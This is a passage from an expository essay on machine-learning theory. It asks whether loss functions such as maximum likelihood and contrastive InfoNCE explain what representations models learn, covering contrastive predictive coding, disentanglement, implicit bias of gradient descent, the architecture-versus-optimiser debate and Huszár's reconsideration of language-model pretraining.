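*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced one of the most influential of these methods. The paper argues that maximum likelihood wastes a model's capacity. An image may contain thousands of bits of information, while naming one of 1,024 categories takes only 10. A model that predicts raw data $x$ from a context $c$ has to account for all of the data's bits, so it uses most of its capacity on detail and often ignores the context. VAEs with strong decoders had a similar problem.

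Contrastive predictive coding keeps the prediction and drops the reconstruction. In the version for speech, an encoder turns each 10-millisecond slice of sound into a vector $z$, and a second network summarises the slices so far in a context vector $c$. The model then sees $N$ candidate slices. One really does come from a given distance ahead in the recording, and the other $N-1$ are random slices, known as negative samples. The model gives each candidate a positive score $f(x,c)=\exp(z^\top W c)$, where $W$ is a learned matrix, and training minimises

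$$\mathcal{L}_N = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{f(x_{\text{real}},c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(x_j,c)}\right].$$

This loss, InfoNCE, is the cross-entropy of a multiple-choice question. Minimizing it is still maximum likelihood in a sense, but of the correct answer rather than of the sound.

The real candidate comes from $p(x\mid c)$ and the others come from $p(x)$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that candidate $i$ is the real one is

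$$\frac{p(x_i\mid c)/p(x_i)}{\sum_j p(x_j\mid c)/p(x_j)},$$

so the loss is lowest when $f(x,c)$ is proportional to $p(x\mid c)/p(x)$. Suppose a slice consists of a speech sound $s$ and some microphone hiss $n$ that has nothing to do with the speech or the context. The ratio is then

$$\frac{p(s\mid c)\,p(n)}{p(s)\,p(n)} = \frac{p(s\mid c)}{p(s)},$$

and the hiss cancels. A model trained to give the sound itself a high probability would have to learn the distribution of the hiss as well.

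The average logarithm of this ratio is the mutual information between $x$ and $c$. Van den Oord and colleagues show that

$$I(x;c) \;\ge\; \log N - \mathcal{L}_N,$$

so reducing the loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information. Take a context that is a fair coin and a future that copies it, which share $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats. With two candidates, the wrong one looks the same as the right one half the time, the best possible loss is 0.347, and the bound is also 0.347. With ten candidates the bound rises to about 0.640. It can never exceed $\log N$, so large amounts of shared information need a very large number of candidates.

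The results were good for the time. The table below gives the accuracy of linear classifiers at identifying speech sounds (41 classes) and speakers (251 classes).

| Features | Speech sound | Speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 27.6% | 1.9% |
| Standard hand-designed audio features | 39.7% | 17.6% |
| Contrastive predictive coding | 64.6% | 97.4% |
| Same network trained with labels | 74.6% | 98.5% |

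On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a linear probe reached 48.7% accuracy, about nine percentage points above the previous best for unsupervised methods. On text, the method did about as well as skip-thought vectors, an older technique that trains by maximum likelihood on neighbouring sentences, but was much faster to train.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the details of the pretext task. The speech model reached 64.6% when it had to predict up to 12 slices ahead, but only 28.5% when it had to predict two, barely better than an untrained network. Neighbouring slices of sound are so similar that a model can presumably pick the right one without learning anything about speech.

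### Mutual information as an explanation

Van den Oord and colleagues described their method as a way to maximise mutual information. This idea goes back to the *InfoMax principle* of the 1980s, which recommends the representation that shares the most information with the input. Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018) also built a method on this principle in *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization*, but they stressed that the objective worked much better when it took account of which parts of an input lie close together.

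Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) tested the explanation directly in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*. They cut images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves and trained one encoder per half to increase the estimated mutual information between the two representations. They then trained a linear probe to identify the digit from the top half's representation. A probe trained on the raw pixels of the top half is about 85% accurate.

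In the first experiment the encoders were invertible by design, meaning that one could always recompute the pixels from the representation. An invertible function doesn't destroy any information, so the true mutual information is the same for every setting of the weights. If mutual information were what mattered, there would be nothing to learn. Yet probe accuracy rose above the pixel baseline during training. Tschannen and colleagues then trained an encoder of the same kind to make the classifier's job as hard as possible, and accuracy fell well below the baseline. (They also point out that a lossless image compressor keeps all the information, but a linear classifier would probably do badly on the compressed bits.)

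In practice, however, practitioners maximise a lower bound on mutual information, such as InfoNCE, and the bound did go up during training. The bound may be a good objective even though mutual information is not.

Two further experiments are evidence against this. The first varied the critic, the function that scores pairs of representations. On one of the two bounds tested, a small neural network as critic gave the highest value, but its features were barely better than raw pixels. The simplest critic, which multiplies the two vectors with a matrix in between, gave the lowest value and the best features.

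In the second experiment, Tschannen and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one to reach the same value of the bound, 2 in some runs and 4 in others. The convolutional network learned clearly better features. The two networks had similar numbers of parameters, and both reached about 94% accuracy when trained with labels, so the convolutional one wasn't simply better at recognising digits. The two accounts disagree about what happens when networks with different architectures reach equal loss on the same data, and the objective-centred account's prediction was wrong here. The experiment used only half-digits, though, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect is elsewhere.

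Tschannen and colleagues suggest that these methods work partly because the critic is simple. When the score is an inner product, the loss pulls the representations of matching pieces together and pushes the others apart, as older work on learning similarity measures did deliberately. This would also explain why contrastive predictive coding did slightly better on speech sounds when the negative samples came from the same speaker (65.5% against 64.6%), even though the proof of the bound requires independent samples. I think that difference is too small to rely on, though.

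### Disentanglement

Other researchers kept the VAE and added terms to its objective. They wanted *disentangled* representations, in which each coordinate corresponds to one factor behind the data, such as an object's size, colour or position. Many expected such representations to make downstream tasks easier to learn.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can achieve this from unlabelled data alone without further assumptions. A simple case shows why. Let an object's size $z_1$ and colour $z_2$ be independent standard normal variables, and define

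$$\hat z_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad \hat z_2 = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

This is a rotation by 45 degrees combined with a reflection, and $\hat z_1$ and $\hat z_2$ are again independent standard normal variables. A decoder that first undoes the change and then draws the object produces the same images, but each coordinate now mixes size and colour. Both models have the same prior and the same distribution of images, so the images give no evidence for one over the other.

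The theorem extends this to any prior that has a density and two or more independent coordinates, because one can convert each coordinate to a normal variable, rotate, and convert back. This result is a little more worrying than the earlier argument about arbitrary rules $r(z\mid x)$, because here the prior stays fixed and the latent keeps all its information. An objective that rewards independent coordinates, or more information, would still not distinguish the two models.

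Real data might have structure that a suitable model could exploit, so Locatello and colleagues also ran a large experiment. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six objectives, six strengths for the added term, seven datasets and 50 random seeds, with the same architecture and optimiser throughout. They measured disentanglement in six ways. On average, the choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in the scores. The objective and the strength of its added term together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed.

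It was also hard to pick out the good runs without labels. Reconstruction error and the ELBO showed no consistent relation to disentanglement. When settings that did well on one dataset and measure were tried on a randomly chosen dataset and measure, they beat or tied with a randomly chosen model only 54.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin flip. Higher disentanglement also didn't reliably reduce the number of labels needed for a downstream task. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the paper, adds that the disentanglement measures don't always agree.

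So the seed mattered about as much as the objective. This result fits poorly with the view that the objective determines what a model learns. It is also not quite what the inductive-bias view would predict, since runs that differ only in their seed have nearly the same inductive bias. When several solutions have the same loss, small random differences in training may determine which one the model learns. The study held architecture fixed, so it could not measure architecture's effect. Tschannen, Bachem and Lucic (2018), in *Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning*, reviewed the field more broadly and concluded that all current methods relied on strong inductive biases and modelling assumptions.

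### A guarantee from conditional independence

*Predicting What You Already Know Helps* (Lee, Lei and colleagues, 2020) supports the objective-centred side. It gives conditions under which any architecture that solves a pretext task perfectly must produce a useful representation.

Split each input into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and let $Y$ be a label with $k$ possible values that matters downstream. The pretext task is to predict $X_2$ from $X_1$ with the smallest squared error, and the representation is the prediction itself. The best possible prediction is the conditional average $\mathbb{E}[X_2\mid X_1]$. Now assume that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once the label is known. Averaging over the label gives

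$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[X_2\mid X_1=x_1] &= \sum_{y} P(Y=y\mid x_1)\;\mathbb{E}[X_2\mid x_1, Y=y]\\
&= \sum_{y} P(Y=y\mid x_1)\;\mathbb{E}[X_2\mid Y=y].
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is always true. The second uses the assumption that, once we know the label, $x_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$. The averages $\mathbb{E}[X_2\mid Y=y]$ don't depend on the input, so we can collect them as the columns of a fixed matrix $A$. The prediction is then $A$ times the vector of label probabilities. If the columns of $A$ are linearly independent, a linear map can recover the label probabilities from the prediction, which is what a linear probe needs.

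Lee and colleagues give the example of predicting the colour of a landscape from a grey image, with a model trained without the labels "desert" and "sea". Suppose desert photographs have average red and blue values of (0.8, 0.2) and sea photographs have (0.1, 0.7). If a perfect model predicts (0.31, 0.55) for a grey image, it must have given desert a probability of 0.3, because $0.3\times(0.8,0.2)+0.7\times(0.1,0.7)=(0.31,0.55)$.

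This avoids the problem with latent variables because the representation is the model's output, and the loss determines the best output uniquely. The result also supports maximum likelihood as an objective, since minimising squared error can be a form of it, as in the curve-fitting example.

However, Lee and colleagues call exact conditional independence "a strong assumption that is rarely satisfied in practice". For example, two halves of a photograph share lighting, camera and background, so they remain dependent even when the label is known. The condition on $A$ can also fail. Suppose the data included forests with average colour (0.45, 0.45), exactly halfway between desert and sea. A model that gave forest a probability of 1 would then make the same prediction as one that split its probability equally between desert and sea, so no probe could distinguish the two cases.

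Lee and colleagues therefore relax the first assumption. They allow extra hidden variables $Z$, so that $X_1$ and $X_2$ need only be roughly independent given both $Y$ and $Z$. In Huszár's illustration, the eyes and the mouth in a photograph of a face are independent given the person's age, gender and ethnicity. The error of a linear predictor then has a bound of roughly

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d_2}{n} \;+\; \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{CI}}^2+\varepsilon_{\text{pre}}^2}{\beta^2}.$$

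Here $n$ is the number of labelled examples, $d_2$ the dimension of $X_2$, and $\sigma^2$ the noise in the labels. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{CI}}$ measures the departure from conditional independence, $\varepsilon_{\text{pre}}$ measures how far the model is from the best pretext prediction, and $\beta$ measures how strongly $X_2$ reflects $Y$ and $Z$. With squared error, $\varepsilon_{\text{pre}}^2$ is the excess pretext loss, so the guarantee improves as the loss falls.

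Putting everything into $Z$ could make the independence exact, but if $Z$ takes $m$ values, $X_2$ must have at least $k\times m$ dimensions and respond differently to every combination. For faces, ten ages, two genders and ten ethnicities already make 200 combinations, without counting lighting or expression. More labelled data doesn't help with the second term either, although fine-tuning might. As Huszár notes, the guarantee covers prediction of the label from $X_1$ alone, while the best predictor would use both $X_1$ and $X_2$.

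I think the result explains how a pretext task *can* work. Whether it explains any particular success depends on how closely the data satisfy the assumptions, which is hard to check for natural images.

### Good and bad minimisers of the same loss

By 2020 the leading contrastive methods for images had switched from predicting the future to matching altered copies of the same image, such as random crops or recoloured versions. Several theorists had proved objective-centred guarantees for this approach, and Saunshi and colleagues set out to show that these guarantees can't explain its success.

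They began with an artificial example. Each input is a list of 50 numbers, all $+1$ or $-1$, and the label depends on a weighted sum of the first ten. An altered copy keeps those ten and shrinks the other 40 by a random factor. This set-up looks ideal because the alterations affect only numbers that are irrelevant to the label.

| Representation | Contrastive loss | Accuracy of linear classifier |
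|---|---|---|
| A perfect one, built by hand | 4.939 | 100% |
| A spurious one, built by hand | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear function | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The first two representations both reach the minimum loss, but one is perfect and the other is no better than guessing. The two trained networks have nearly equal losses but differ by 15 points because of weight decay, a small penalty on large weights. The linear function is almost perfect, although it has the worst loss.

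The spurious solution exists because shrinking a number doesn't change its sign, so the original input can be recovered from any altered copy. Copies of different inputs therefore never coincide, and nothing in the loss favors placing inputs with the same label near each other. Suppose a representation places four photographs, two of cats and two of dogs, at the corners of a square. A straight line can separate the cats from the dogs if the cats are at adjacent corners, but not if they are at opposite corners. Swapping one cat with one dog can turn the first arrangement into the second, and the contrastive loss stays the same because each photograph's copies are still together and every corner still holds one photograph.

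Saunshi and colleagues prove a theorem about this shuffling. It assumes that copies of different inputs never coincide, that the number of inputs is much larger than the dimension of the representation, and that some technical conditions hold. Any representation then has a shuffled counterpart with the same loss or lower and an error close to one half. A guarantee based only on the loss must also hold for the shuffled version, so the error it guarantees can't be much better than guessing. They can prove a useful guarantee for linear functions in the artificial example, because a linear function isn't flexible enough to shuffle the inputs.

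In practice, altered copies of different photographs apparently seldom coincide. Saunshi and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, to identify which of 5,000 images from the same class an altered copy came from. It was right more than 99.5% of the time.

They then trained three architectures on CIFAR-10: a convolutional network (ResNet), a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer. With the full set of standard alterations, all three behaved very similarly, and a lower loss went with higher accuracy. This supports the objective-centred account. The differences grew when the researchers removed random cropping and then horizontal flipping, and became extreme when each image carried 16 extra pixels encoding its identity. The transformer and the Mixer used these pixels to reach a much lower loss than the ResNet, but their accuracy fell close to chance.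 The ResNet ignored the pixels and did well.

Photographs don't normally contain identifying codes, but the researchers also found a bad solution with the standard alterations, by subtracting the class average from each representation before computing the loss. The network then had a low contrastive loss and poor accuracy. Training had to use the labels to find this solution, so ordinary training may never come near it. If it never does, the reason must be something other than the loss.

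The text experiments needed no such tricks. On news articles from four topics, with copies made by deleting 30% of the words, a model that simply averages word vectors reached about 90% accuracy. A transformer got a lower loss but failed at the task. Saunshi and colleagues measured all these losses on unseen data, so overfitting doesn't explain the gap.

HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, replied with a theory that includes the architecture. They show that a model of limited capacity recovers the groupings in the data that suit its architecture and ignores many others. This makes a guarantee possible again, but only for tasks that match those groupings.

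### Image GPT and the case for likelihood

By 2020, most work on images had moved to contrastive objectives, but Mark Chen, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI went back to plain likelihood. *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (2020) trained transformers of the kind used for text to predict images one pixel at a time. The models, known as image GPT, processed a shrunken image as a single long sequence and had no built-in information about the two-dimensional structure of images. The team trained linear probes on the vectors inside the network, which had no separate latent variable for a decoder to ignore.

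On CIFAR-10 a probe reached 96.3%, slightly above the 95.3% from SimCLR, the leading contrastive method. On ImageNet the largest model, with 6.8 billion parameters, reached 72.0%. SimCLR reached 76.5% with a small fraction of the parameters and much larger images. Critics who said that likelihood wastes capacity on detail seem to have been too pessimistic, since it could produce excellent features, but they seem to have been right that it needs a lot of computation to do so.

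Models with better likelihood also had better features. As each model trained, its loss on unseen images fell and its probe accuracy rose, and larger models finished with lower loss and higher accuracy. Even at the same loss, however, larger models had better features than smaller ones. The best features came from layers near the middle of the network, although the loss directly measures only the output. The objective-centred account explains the overall trend well, but it does not by itself explain the gap between models of different sizes.

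DINOv3, which Meta released in 2025 and trained without labels, has since surpassed all these accuracies. A linear probe on it reaches about 88% on ImageNet. Its main objective trains one network to match another network's output on different views of an image, so it is neither pixel likelihood nor InfoNCE.

Contrastive learning is still widely used in 2026, and theory now describes more precisely when minimising its loss is enough to learn a faithful representation. In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) assume that a few hidden factors generate each image, and call a representation faithful if it preserves the distances between those factors. In an idealised setting where the two images in a matching pair can differ in every factor, the representation with the lowest loss is always faithful. If the pairs always share some factor, a distorted representation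 can have a lower loss than any faithful one. With a corrected loss, faithful representations can be optimal again, but so can distorted ones. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit the prediction that architecture matters more when the pairs are less varied. Saunshi and colleagues found much the same when they removed cropping.

Huszár's plane therefore applies to objectives other than likelihood. Saunshi and colleagues drew nearly the same plot for contrastive learning, with loss against accuracy, and found that representations with the same minimal loss could be perfect or useless. An objective can rule out such ties when the data meet conditions like those of Lee and colleagues. Otherwise, changing the objective changes which representations tie, and the architecture and training procedure still determine which of them the model learns.

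## By 2023: how attention moved from the loss function to the training process

Meanwhile, researchers were asking a similar question in a simpler setting, which was why ordinary image classifiers trained on labelled photographs work on new ones. The textbook answer depended on the size of the *model class*, the set of all functions a model can compute by varying its parameters. If the class is small, most possible sets of labels match none of its functions. A function that does match the training labels is therefore unlikely to do so by coincidence, and the match should carry over to new examples.

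### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that this answer doesn't work for neural networks. They replaced the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs with random ones and trained standard networks on them without changing any settings. These are the results without weight decay or altered copies of the images:

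| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.75% | 100% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.39% | 100% |

Networks trained on random labels memorised them almost perfectly, and this took only a small constant factor longer than learning the true ones. Their test accuracy stayed at about 10%, the level of guessing, because random labels contain no information about the test images. On ImageNet, a larger network reached 95.2% training accuracy on more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Networks could even memorise labels for images made of pure noise.

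This is fatal to any guarantee that depends only on the model class. One standard measure of a class's size is its Rademacher complexity. Label $n$ examples $+1$ or $-1$ by tossing coins, and find the function in the class that agrees best with the tosses:

$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\sup_{h}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,h(x_i)\right].$$

The value ranges from near 0 for a class that can't fit noise to 1 for a class that can fit any labels. In the classical theory, the gap between training and test error is at most roughly this value, so a value near 1 guarantees nothing about the gap.

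*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why it doesn't help to consider only the functions that training can reach, even if they are a much smaller class. If that class were simple, training and test error would have to be close. Test error must be high when the labels are random, so training error would be high too, but it was about zero.

Removing both weight decay and random cropping lowered the small Inception network's test accuracy only from 89.05% to 85.75%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such measures help but are neither necessary nor sufficient for generalization.

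It's easy to construct a bad solution by training a network on the true training labels together with wrong labels for the test images. That network will have no training errors but terrible test accuracy. The training loss doesn't depend on the test images, so ordinary training could in principle produce the same network, but in practice it doesn't. The table also shows that the architecture matters a great deal. The first and third networks both got every training label right and had similar numbers of parameters, yet their test accuracies differed by 33 points.

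Wilson denies that any of this required rethinking generalisation. Older methods such as Gaussian processes behave in the same way, and a guarantee that goes back decades can tell the two cases apart. Give every possible classifier $h$ a weight $P(h)$ before seeing the data, with the weights summing to at most one. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

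The size of the class does not appear in the bound. If $P(h)=2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the number of bits in a compressed description of the classifier, then classifiers with short descriptions get good guarantees. With 50,000 training examples, no training errors and $\delta=0.05$, a classifier with a 1,000-bit description has a test error of at most 8.3%. A classifier that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes needs about 166,000 bits, so its bound is 107%, which is useless.

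Real networks don't compress to 1,000 bits, but Wilson cites a bound of this kind that puts the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters below 16.6%. This seems to explain well how a network from an enormous class can come with a guarantee. It doesn't explain why training produces networks with short descriptions when networks with longer descriptions fit just as well.

### Two biases that researchers can calculate

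Suppose a model has two weights, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a single training example that requires $x_1+x_2=2$. Every point on a line fits perfectly, including $(1,1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(5,-3)$. Gradient descent on the squared error follows the gradient of

$$L = \tfrac12(x_1+x_2-2)^2, \qquad \nabla L = (x_1+x_2-2)\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two entries of the gradient are always equal, so each step changes both weights by the same amount. Starting from $(0,0)$ with a step size of 0.25, training passes through $(0.5,0.5)$, $(0.75,0.75)$ and $(0.875,0.875)$ on its way to $(1,1)$. This is the solution with the smallest norm, or distance from zero. Its norm is about 1.41, compared with 2 for $(2,0)$ and 5.83 for $(5,-3)$. Different starting weights can lead to a different solution. If training starts from $(3,0)$, the difference between the weights stays at 3, so training ends at $(2.5,-0.5)$.

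The same thing happens in any linear regression with more weights than examples. Put the examples in the rows of a matrix $A$ and the targets in a vector $b$, so that a perfect fit means $Ax=b$. The gradient is $A^\top(Ax-b)$, which is a weighted sum of the rows of $A$. If training starts from zero and converges to a perfect fit $\hat x$, then $\hat x$ is also a weighted sum of the rows, $\hat x=A^\top\alpha$. Any other perfect fit is $\hat x+v$ for some $v$ with $Av=0$. Since $\hat x^\top v=\alpha^\top Av=0$,

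$$\|\hat x+v\|^2 = \|\hat x\|^2+\|v\|^2 > \|\hat x\|^2 .$$

So gradient descent finds the perfect fit with the smallest norm, although the loss contains no term for the norm. (This is also where the 3/14 in the curve-fitting example came from.)

A different optimiser can give a different answer. If the example requires $2x_1+x_2=5$, gradient descent from zero moves the two weights in the ratio 2 to 1 and ends at $(2,1)$. An optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, as Adam does at its first step, moves both weights equally and ends at $(5/3,5/3)$.

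However, a smaller norm does not always mean a lower test error. Zhang and colleagues used the minimum-norm method to classify handwritten digits and got a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with wavelets lowered the error to 0.6% but raised the norm from about 220 to 390. The bias toward small norms selects one solution for a given set of features, and the choice of features can affect the error more.

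Unlike squared error, cross-entropy often has no perfect fit at any finite setting of the weights. For a linear classifier with labels $y=\pm1$, the loss on an example is $\ln(1+e^{-y\,w^\top x})$. If a flat boundary separates the two classes, scaling up the $w$ that defines it keeps lowering the loss toward zero. This is true of every separating boundary, so a vanishing loss doesn't determine which one to use.

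Gradient descent does pick one. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after $t$ steps the weights are

$$w(t)=\hat w\ln t+\rho(t), \qquad \hat w=\arg\min_w\|w\|^2\ \text{ subject to }\ y_n\,w^\top x_n\ge 1\ \text{ for all } n,$$

where the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows much more slowly than $\ln t$. The vector $\hat w$ gives the maximum-margin boundary, the one whose distance to the closest training examples is as large as possible. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, maximum margin plays the role here that minimum norm plays in regression.

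The loss falls exponentially with the score $y\,w^\top x$, so an example with a score of 10 has about $e^{10}\approx 22{,}000$ times as much weight in the gradient as one with a score of 20. Late in training, only the examples nearest the boundary noticeably affect the gradient, and each step increases their scores.

The loss falls like $1/t$ in the number of training steps $t$, but the error in the direction of the weights falls only like $1/\ln t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the error in direction. Someone watching the loss might conclude that training had finished while the classifier was still improving.

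Logistic regression is maximum likelihood, so this is a case where the optimiser determines which solution the model learns because the likelihood alone does not. The theorem doesn't directly cover language models, which are not linear and cannot predict text perfectly, because the same context can have several continuations. Soudry and colleagues also stress that the result is specific to gradient descent and that using Adam would change it.

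### Optimiser or architecture?

Many researchers concluded that the optimiser was the main reason neural networks generalise, because it seemed to keep training away from the many weight settings that fit the training data perfectly but do badly on new data. Others doubted that training needed the optimiser's help in this way. If most of the settings that fit the training data also do well on new data, almost any method of finding one will succeed.

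A very small model shows how this could be. Let the input $x$ be 0 or 1, and let the output be "yes" if $wx+b>0$ and "no" otherwise. The model can compute four functions: always yes, always no, copy the input, and invert it. If we draw $w$ and $b$ at random between $-1$ and $1$, each of the two constant functions has probability 3/8 and each of the other two has probability 1/8. So even without training, each of the simpler, constant functions is three times as likely as either of the others.

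In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) found a far stronger version of this in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. The inputs have $2^7=128$ possible combinations, which gives $2^{128}$, or about $3.4\times10^{38}$, possible functions. The network can compute nearly all of them. If they were equally likely, ten billion random draws would almost certainly all give different functions.

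Some functions came up repeatedly. A curve that fitted the frequencies well gives the most common function a probability of about 1% and implies that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, though most of that range is extrapolation, since ten billion draws can't measure it. The common functions were all simple, meaning that a compression program could describe their 128 outputs briefly. The usual form of gradient descent is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a few examples. Valle Pérez and colleagues concluded that SGD may help generalisation but isn't its fundamental source.

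In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared networks trained in the usual way with networks whose weights are drawn at random. They trained between ten thousand and a million networks per experiment and counted how often each complete set of test predictions came up. They then estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would give the same predictions. The two frequencies agreed closely for several architectures, datasets and optimisers, with smaller differences that depended on settings such as the batch size.

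This is fairly strong evidence for the architecture side, with two reservations. The estimate for random weights relies on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. The researchers also usually stopped training as soon as the networks made no errors on the training data, so the bias towards large margins, which develops slowly, had little time to take effect.

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang et al. (2023) trained networks without gradients. Their "guess and check" method draws random weights until a draw classifies every training example correctly. With very few training examples, the resulting networks were about as accurate on test data as networks trained with SGD. The method is impractical for much larger training sets, because a random yes-or-no function fits 16 examples once in 65,536 tries on average, and each extra example doubles the number of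 tries needed.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in this comparison. Chiang et al. had started SGD from unusually large weights. Large weights produce large scores, so the loss is already tiny by the time every label is right, and training practically stops there. Peleg and Hein trained networks on 16 images to tell handwritten 0s from 7s:

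| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD from the large starting weights | 83.6% |
| SGD from standard starting weights | 96.3% |

The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change how these networks classify. A coin toss would get 50%, so the architecture accounts for a large part of the success here, and SGD with suitable starting weights accounts for much of the rest. Peleg and Hein also took random networks that already fit the data perfectly and trained them further with SGD, and nearly all of them improved.

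Wider networks did better under SGD but not under guess and check, so the benefit of width came from the optimiser. Deeper networks did worse under guess and check and no better under SGD, which suggests that the effect of depth came from the architecture, at least with so little data. In these small experiments, width doesn't seem to have helped by making good solutions take up a larger share of the space of possible weights, which is how Wilson suggests that adding parameters helps.

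In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) have since proved a theorem that supports the architecture side. They consider a large network with weights drawn uniformly at random from all those that fit the training data, and assume that some much smaller network can explain the data. The large network can contain the small one while the large network's other units are almost disconnected, so the weights leading into those units can take nearly any value. The small network therefore corresponds to a volume of weight settings in the large one that far exceeds the volume of bad fits once there are enough data.

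If the small network has width $w$ and depth $d$ and the large one has width $W$ and depth $D$, the chance of a wrong prediction on a new input is at most about

$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. For a small network of width 10 and depth 3 inside one of width 1,000 and depth 10, the numerator is 300,000, although the large network has about ten million weights. A version of the result still holds when some training labels are wrong. The theorem shows that a good optimiser isn't always necessary. It doesn't show that optimisers make no difference in practice, and whether a small network can explain a given real dataset is an empirical question.

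The evidence above comes from theory and small classifiers, but there is now some from language models. In work from November 2026, Teney and colleagues tuned the nonlinear functions inside small models. They also tested a transformer whose internal layers they froze at their random starting values, training only the parts that convert tokens to vectors and back. On mathematics questions, the standard version reached 22.3% accuracy and the version with tuned functions reached 39.5%. So some of the architecture's bias is present before training. Tuning the functions on scrambled text gave very poor results, which suggests that the original tuned functions had captured some of the data's structure and not just the frequency of each token.

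On both accounts, training selects among solutions with the same loss, so the dispute over maximum likelihood hardly depends on which account is closer to the truth.

### Why Huszár changed his mind

This research undermined Huszár's 2017 argument that a high likelihood and a useful representation were unrelated in principle. His view was already changing when he wrote *a roadmap for Principled Deep Learning*, a set of slides that cites papers from 2020. In the slides, he lists the optimiser's implicit regularisation as a research theme and asks under what assumptions maximum likelihood is a good criterion.

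In March 2023 Huszár published a much fuller reconsideration in a blog post of his own, *We May be Surprised Again*. It describes how theorists, himself included, had repeatedly been wrong about deep learning. When their theory couldn't explain why a new method should work, they concluded that it probably didn't. They had expected noisy gradient descent to get stuck in bad solutions, and models with too many parameters to fail on new data. Huszár counts his own argument about maximum likelihood and representations among these mistakes. He writes that the bad solutions do exist, but that training finds them less often than he had feared.

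He recalls that around 2018 people whose judgement he respected became excited about training language models by maximum likelihood. In 2018 OpenAI released GPT, a next-token predictor that did well on a range of language tasks after fine-tuning. His 2017 argument gave him a reason to dismiss the excitement, since he saw nothing special about maximum likelihood. He was just as sceptical in 2020, when GPT-3 could do some tasks from only a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives a model to continue.

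He had a semi-formal case against GPT-3, which he calls the prompt-length argument. It is modelled on the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which concern averages over every possible task. Suppose four inputs have yes-or-no labels, and a learner has seen three of the labels. Two labellings of all four inputs fit what it has seen, one with "yes" for the fourth input and one with "no". If every labelling is equally likely, no method can guess the fourth label correctly more than half the time.

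Huszár's version replaces accuracy with prompt length. A sufficiently powerful language model could do almost any text-based task given a long enough prompt, but a very long prompt has no practical use. He guessed that a theorem would show that all language models need equally long prompts on average over all possible tasks. For example, if the prompts for four tasks had to total 400 tokens, a model that needed only 10 tokens for each of two tasks would need 380 for the other two combined.

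A useful model must therefore need only short prompts for the tasks people care about, and long ones for the rest. But Huszár saw nothing in maximum likelihood that favoured useful tasks over useless ones, so he thought it would be an extraordinary coincidence if training produced a model good at the useful ones. He thought that fine-tuning on useful tasks could make a model favour them, as OpenAI later did with InstructGPT, but that pretraining alone could not.

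The supposed theorem is doubtful, as Huszár himself allows. Only a limited number of tasks can have short prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are only 50,000 one-token prompts, so at most 50,000 tasks can have one. But the total prompt length across tasks need not be the same for every model. A model that responded to every prompt the same way would waste nearly all of its short prompts, and a better model could need shorter prompts for many tasks without needing longer ones for any.

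Huszár thinks his main mistake was treating his inability to think of anything that would break the symmetry as evidence that nothing did. He then used this to dismiss reports that GPT-3 was useful, attributing them to people remembering its successes and excusing its failures. He now says he should have reasoned in the other direction, that if GPT-3 is useful, something in the training process must favour useful tasks, even if nobody has identified it.

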